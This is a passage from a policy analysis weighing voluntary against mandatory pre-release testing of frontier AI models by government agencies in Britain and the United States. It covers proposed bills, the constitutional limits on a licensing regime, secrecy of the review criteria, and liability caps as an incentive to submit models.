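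British ministers also worry about losing access to AI models. In May 2026, a minister told Parliament that UK AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief. It did this without legal powers. In December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds said that Britain could lose access to American and Chinese models if it forced developers to accept independent testing. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports his view that having "no one to regulate" is as bad as having no regulation.

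Companies sometimes keep products out of a market because of its rules. In 2024 Meta withheld some Llama models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. But most leading developers still sell in the EU, where the AI Office can demand access to their models. Britain is a much smaller market, so Reynolds's worry is reasonable, though he may overstate the risk.

### The case for a legal duty

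When submission is voluntary, companies can stop cooperating at any time. Several agreed at a British summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly, by the following year MPs were worried about reports that UK AISI couldn't get access to some of those models. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access first.

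The White House's short-lived request that developers withhold models from UK AISI also shows the limits of a British law requiring submission. If the UK ordered a developer to submit a model and the US government ordered it not to, the developer would probably obey the US government and delay its British launch. The law would therefore be more effective when a company is reluctant to submit a model than when the US government objects.

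If testing is voluntary, a company that expects its safeguards to do badly has the most reason to decline, so the results may come mainly from companies that were already careful.

Even when a company submits, it can ignore the results. If UK AISI found a universal jailbreak the day before a launch, it could only warn the company and ministers. A committee of MPs and peers wants a single statutory oversight body that can impose sanctions on AI companies, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

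A legal duty would also protect careful companies from less careful rivals. In this invented example, two companies have similar models ready on the same day. Testing would save each company $50 million by preventing a later scandal, but a company that waits 30 days for testing while its rival launches would lose $200 million in business to it. The table shows the first company's gain or loss.

| | Rival submits and waits | Rival launches at once |
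|---|---|---|
| First company submits and waits | +$50 million | −$150 million |
| First company launches at once | +$200 million | $0 |

The first company does better by launching immediately, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so neither submits and both miss out on the $50 million. A law that made both wait would leave both better off. In practice, the leading developers mostly submit, so either the benefits or the pressure to take part must be greater than in this example.

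Mandatory submission would treat developers equally only if it covered all of them. A national rule can cover foreign companies that sell hosted models in the country, as the EU's does, but it can't stop people from downloading open-weight models from abroad. A requirement that covered only closed models would give developers of open models a commercial advantage.

A duty to wait for a test could also become a long ban on deployment if the agency lacked the staff to run the test. CAISI has a small budget and would need more money before such a duty began.

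### Is the American scheme voluntary in name only?

Critics on the left and the right argue that the United States already has a licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes a similar argument. The June order states that it is not intended to create a mandatory licence, so the critics' case depends on what officials have done since.

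The threat of export controls is the best evidence for the view that voluntary submission is mandatory in practice. Two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI had not received a formal order, but it acted as if it needed permission. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

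Officials also have a say in which customers get a model early. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that this could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Under the order, officials get this say only when a developer opts in, so it is a drawback of taking part.

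Government contracts are another possible source of pressure. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. The dispute grew out of negotiations over a contract for classified work and shows that officials will use their purchasing power against a developer. But there is no public evidence that they have threatened a company's contracts because it refused to submit a model or safeguard.

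The critics claim more than the evidence supports. In June and July, the government controlled when two leading companies could offer their strongest models to the public, so it is misleading to call those releases "voluntary". But neither company is known to have refused a test, and Anthropic faced this control even though it took part in testing. Both episodes also came before officials finished the framework in August.

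A licensing system normally requires permission for every product of a certain kind and penalises anyone who sells without it. The American framework leaves out open models, and no developer is publicly known to have faced consequences for declining a review under it. The framework is therefore better described as informal control over a few companies than as licensing. It would become much closer to licensing if a leading developer skipped the review and the Commerce Department then restricted its model.

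Informal control can be worse for a developer than licensing. A company that is refused a licence usually receives reasons and can appeal, but one that agrees to a request has no decision to challenge, even if it agreed only because it feared what would happen if it refused.

### The cost of secrecy

The government has not published the framework's criteria, which mainly hurts developers, or most of its test results, which mainly hurts everyone else.

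A large company that has read the review criteria can plan its launch date around them, while a start-up about to release its first frontier model without seeing them has to guess. Semafor reports concern in the industry that companies outside the August briefing may not opt in because they know too little about the review. Officials told the invited companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework, even though they would not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview.

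Outsiders also can't check whether officials treat companies alike. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but if it did, outsiders couldn't compare the decision with a published rule.

Officials have good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train a model on them, and foreign governments could learn which attacks worry the United States most. De Mooy proposes keeping the methods classified but publishing the thresholds, as export-control rules have done for decades. An encryption exporter could look up the permitted key length without learning how the NSA would try to break the code.

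A model's hacking ability is harder to reduce to one number than the length of an encryption key. If the government published a cutoff score, a developer might train its model to score just below it. De Mooy allows for a public screen that changes over time, and officials could keep the power to review a model that scored suspiciously close to the cutoff. Developers would still know much more than they do now about which models would be reviewed.

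If CAISI finds that a certain encoding gets past one company's classifier but doesn't publish the result, other developers can't check their own classifiers for the same weakness unless CAISI tells them. Without published results, Congress also lacks the evidence it needs to decide whether voluntary testing is working. A legal duty would add little if companies routinely fix what CAISI finds, but the case for one would be strong if they often launch with known weaknesses.

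Publishing later would solve much of this. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, generally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An agency could similarly publish its main results once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. Some universal jailbreaks may take longer than the set period to fix, so the agency could announce that a jailbreak exists and keep the method secret.

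### The British proposals

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published the most detailed British proposal, *Guardrails for growth*, on November 18, 2026. The MPs praise UK AISI's work but point out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. They identify ten gaps in British safeguards and want ministers to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

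Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the recommendations. Four of them bear directly on submission:

- Access: developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access.
- Evidence before release: developers would have to support their safety claims, and independent experts would scrutinise the assessments before deployment.
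- Power to stop: a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, could delay or prohibit a deployment, suspend a service and pause high-risk training or testing.
- Retesting: a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

Under the retesting rule, a regulator could have required an assessment of Anthropic's August change to Fable 5's biology classifier if it considered the change material.

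The MPs heard developers promise not to release unsafe models, but the companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, using technical evidence from UK AISI. That would leave the decision to people voters can remove. The regulator would still need to know how many hours a safeguard should withstand a red team before it could fairly block a model.

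Governments normally have two months to answer a committee's report, so a formal reply is due in mid-January 2027. Reynolds's comments in December suggest that the government will reject mandatory testing. In September, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, it also rejected a proposed "last-resort power" to shut down a malfunctioning model, arguing that blocking access in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing models elsewhere. But it hasn't ruled out all legislation. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair that month that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

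The British government has not fulfilled an earlier promise. In January 2025 it agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It also promised to put UK AISI on a statutory footing.

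Prime Minister Andy Burnham prefers an international agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists checks by independent experts among the four guardrails he wants other countries to accept. At home, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. Under the international plan, leaders would sign a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. An agreement between governments could ease Reynolds's worry about access, because developers would face similar rules in several markets. But it is at least a year away, and the committee warns ministers not to delay domestic safeguards while they negotiate.

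### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed a larger federal role in testing, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release.

| Proposal | Main backers | What developers would have to do | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Representatives Gottheimer (Democrat) and Lawler (Republican) | Give the NSA access before release and after substantial changes | Yes, unless it misses its deadline |
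| Senate negotiations | Senators Thune and Cruz (Republicans) and Klobuchar (Democrat) | Show reasonable precautions on request; accept government auditors | Possibly, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Representatives Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | Hire a licensed auditor | Developers could ignore the auditor's recommendations |
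| Future of AI Innovation Act | Senators Cantwell and Hickenlooper (Democrats), Young and Blackburn (Republicans) | No duty to submit; CAISI would gain a basis in law | No |

The American AI Security Act comes closest to a licence. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the NSA didn't finish within those 60 days, the developer could release the model anyway.

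That default gives developers a protection missing from the published terms of the June order. The bill's main weakness for safeguards is that the NSA's examination would focus on what a model can do in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. Developers would have to hand over information about their safety tests, but MeriTalk does not mention any requirement for the NSA itself to attack the safeguards. It is also unclear whether a new classifier would count as a substantial change to the model. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

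The Senate plan would rely more on the courts. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test products. The senators had not publicly defined "reasonable", and without an agreed standard for safeguards, judges might have to define it case by case.

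Some of these proposals would also limit state laws. The Senate negotiators discussed blocking states from enforcing their own rules on certain AI risks, and the Obernolte-Trahan draft would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A single national rule would be simpler for developers. But if Congress replaced state duties with an audit whose advice companies could ignore, the public might have less protection.

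Other senators want to move faster or further. In September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). A bill they introduced in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme. In October, Cantwell published principles for a broader law that would give the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

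Some developers support binding rules too. IBTimes UK reports that in a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for AI legislation, including testing, audits and independent evaluators. If Congress adopted them, the law would require testing by a qualified outsider. Amodei knows the technology well, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. A large company can afford evaluators more easily than a small competitor, and a company that already pays for safeguards gains an advantage when its rivals have to do the same.

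The biggest obstacle to mandatory submission is President Trump, who said in September that existing powers were adequate. In another statement that month, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The administration's position softened somewhat in October, when its AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Reporting an incident is a much lighter duty than submitting a model before release.

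The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. The new Democratic majority can introduce its own version but would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

### What American law allows

An executive order directs federal agencies. To impose a duty on a private company, the president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety-test results. That law lets the government collect information about industry, but it would be a weak basis for requiring approval of each model.

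Export-control law gives officials more power over foreign users, but using it to control releases to Americans would stretch the law. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims power over a question of vast economic and political significance. A developer could cite that ruling against a general licensing requirement for AI models. Suing would still be difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. The developer would probably have to show that officials had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

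Congress could authorize mandatory submission, but the law would have to comply with the First Amendment. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with the encryption researcher Daniel Bernstein that requiring export licences for source code unlawfully restrained speech before publication. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules, so the ruling never became a binding precedent. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

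It is unclear how far these rulings extend to AI. Publishing a model's weights resembles publishing code more closely than selling access to a hosted model does. Courts have also not settled whether a model's answers are protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

A duty to let officials test a model is probably safer legally than a power to stop its release, because the developer remains free to publish. If courts treated AI models as speech, a power to block release might need protections like those required for film licensing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's licensing system because it lacked basic protections. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the film isn't legally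 protected, and that the court must rule promptly. The Senate negotiators' interest in federal courts could lead to something similar, but Reuters describes companies challenging the government's decision, which means the developer would have to sue.

Informal pressure can violate the First Amendment too. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices about titles it considered objectionable and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. The commission couldn't ban a book, but the Supreme Court found that its veiled threats amounted to censorship. A developer might use this case to challenge a government "request" to delay releasing a model, but it would first have to persuade a court that the release was speech.

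The risk is greatest if officials use safety reviews to change the political slant of a model's answers. The Center for American Progress fears that the administration could secretly demand such changes as a condition of release, though the Center cites no case of this happening. A published list of the harms that reviewers may consider would make such demands harder to impose.

### Between a request and a licence

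The arguments on both sides point towards a limited duty. Developers of the most capable hosted models would have to submit their safeguards for testing by a fixed deadline and tell the agency about later changes. They could release the model when the deadline passed, unless the government persuaded a judge that the release would probably cause severe harm. The agency would publish what it tested and, after a delay, what it found. Companies could not opt out of testing, but testers would not have to certify that a model is safe.

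The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Had this power existed in June, the government could have paused Fable 5 for a few days without relying on nationality rules, and Anthropic could have seen the evidence and answered it in court.

California has taken a lighter approach by requiring developers to disclose how they manage risks. The Carnegie report calls this "trust but verify" because companies design their own practices and public bodies check their claims. It recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. This approach suits a young science because it produces evidence for later laws, but it is less suitable when one failure could be catastrophic, since the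 evidence may come too late.

Governments could also use their own purchases as an incentive, as the United States does with FIPS 140 for encryption. A similar rule for AI could require agencies to buy only models whose safeguards a qualified tester had examined. A public rule that applied to every seller would be much fairer than using contracts to penalize one company. But it would have little effect on a developer that didn't want federal business.

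Ball proposes protecting certified developers from lawsuits, which might attract more companies. The SAFETY Act, an American law from 2002, limits liability without removing it. A company can ask the Department of Homeland Security to review its anti-terrorism technology. If the department approves the technology, the law caps the company's liability after a terrorist attack at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry.

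Capping liability for developers that submit could be enough to make submission worthwhile. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 2% chance each year of losing a $5 billion lawsuit over a jailbreak, an expected cost of $100 million. Submitting its safeguards would delay its one major launch that year by 30 days and cost $60 million. If submitting also capped its liability at $1 billion, its expected legal cost would fall to $20 million. The developer would gain an expected $20 million by submitting, and a victim could still recover up to $1 billion.

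The developer should lose the liability cap if it hid a known jailbreak from the testers or weakened the safeguard after testing without telling them. The cap would work best as an incentive for companies that expect lawsuits and have the money to pay damages. A small developer with few assets may care little about a billion-dollar claim, so the law may have to require it to submit a dangerous model's safeguards.
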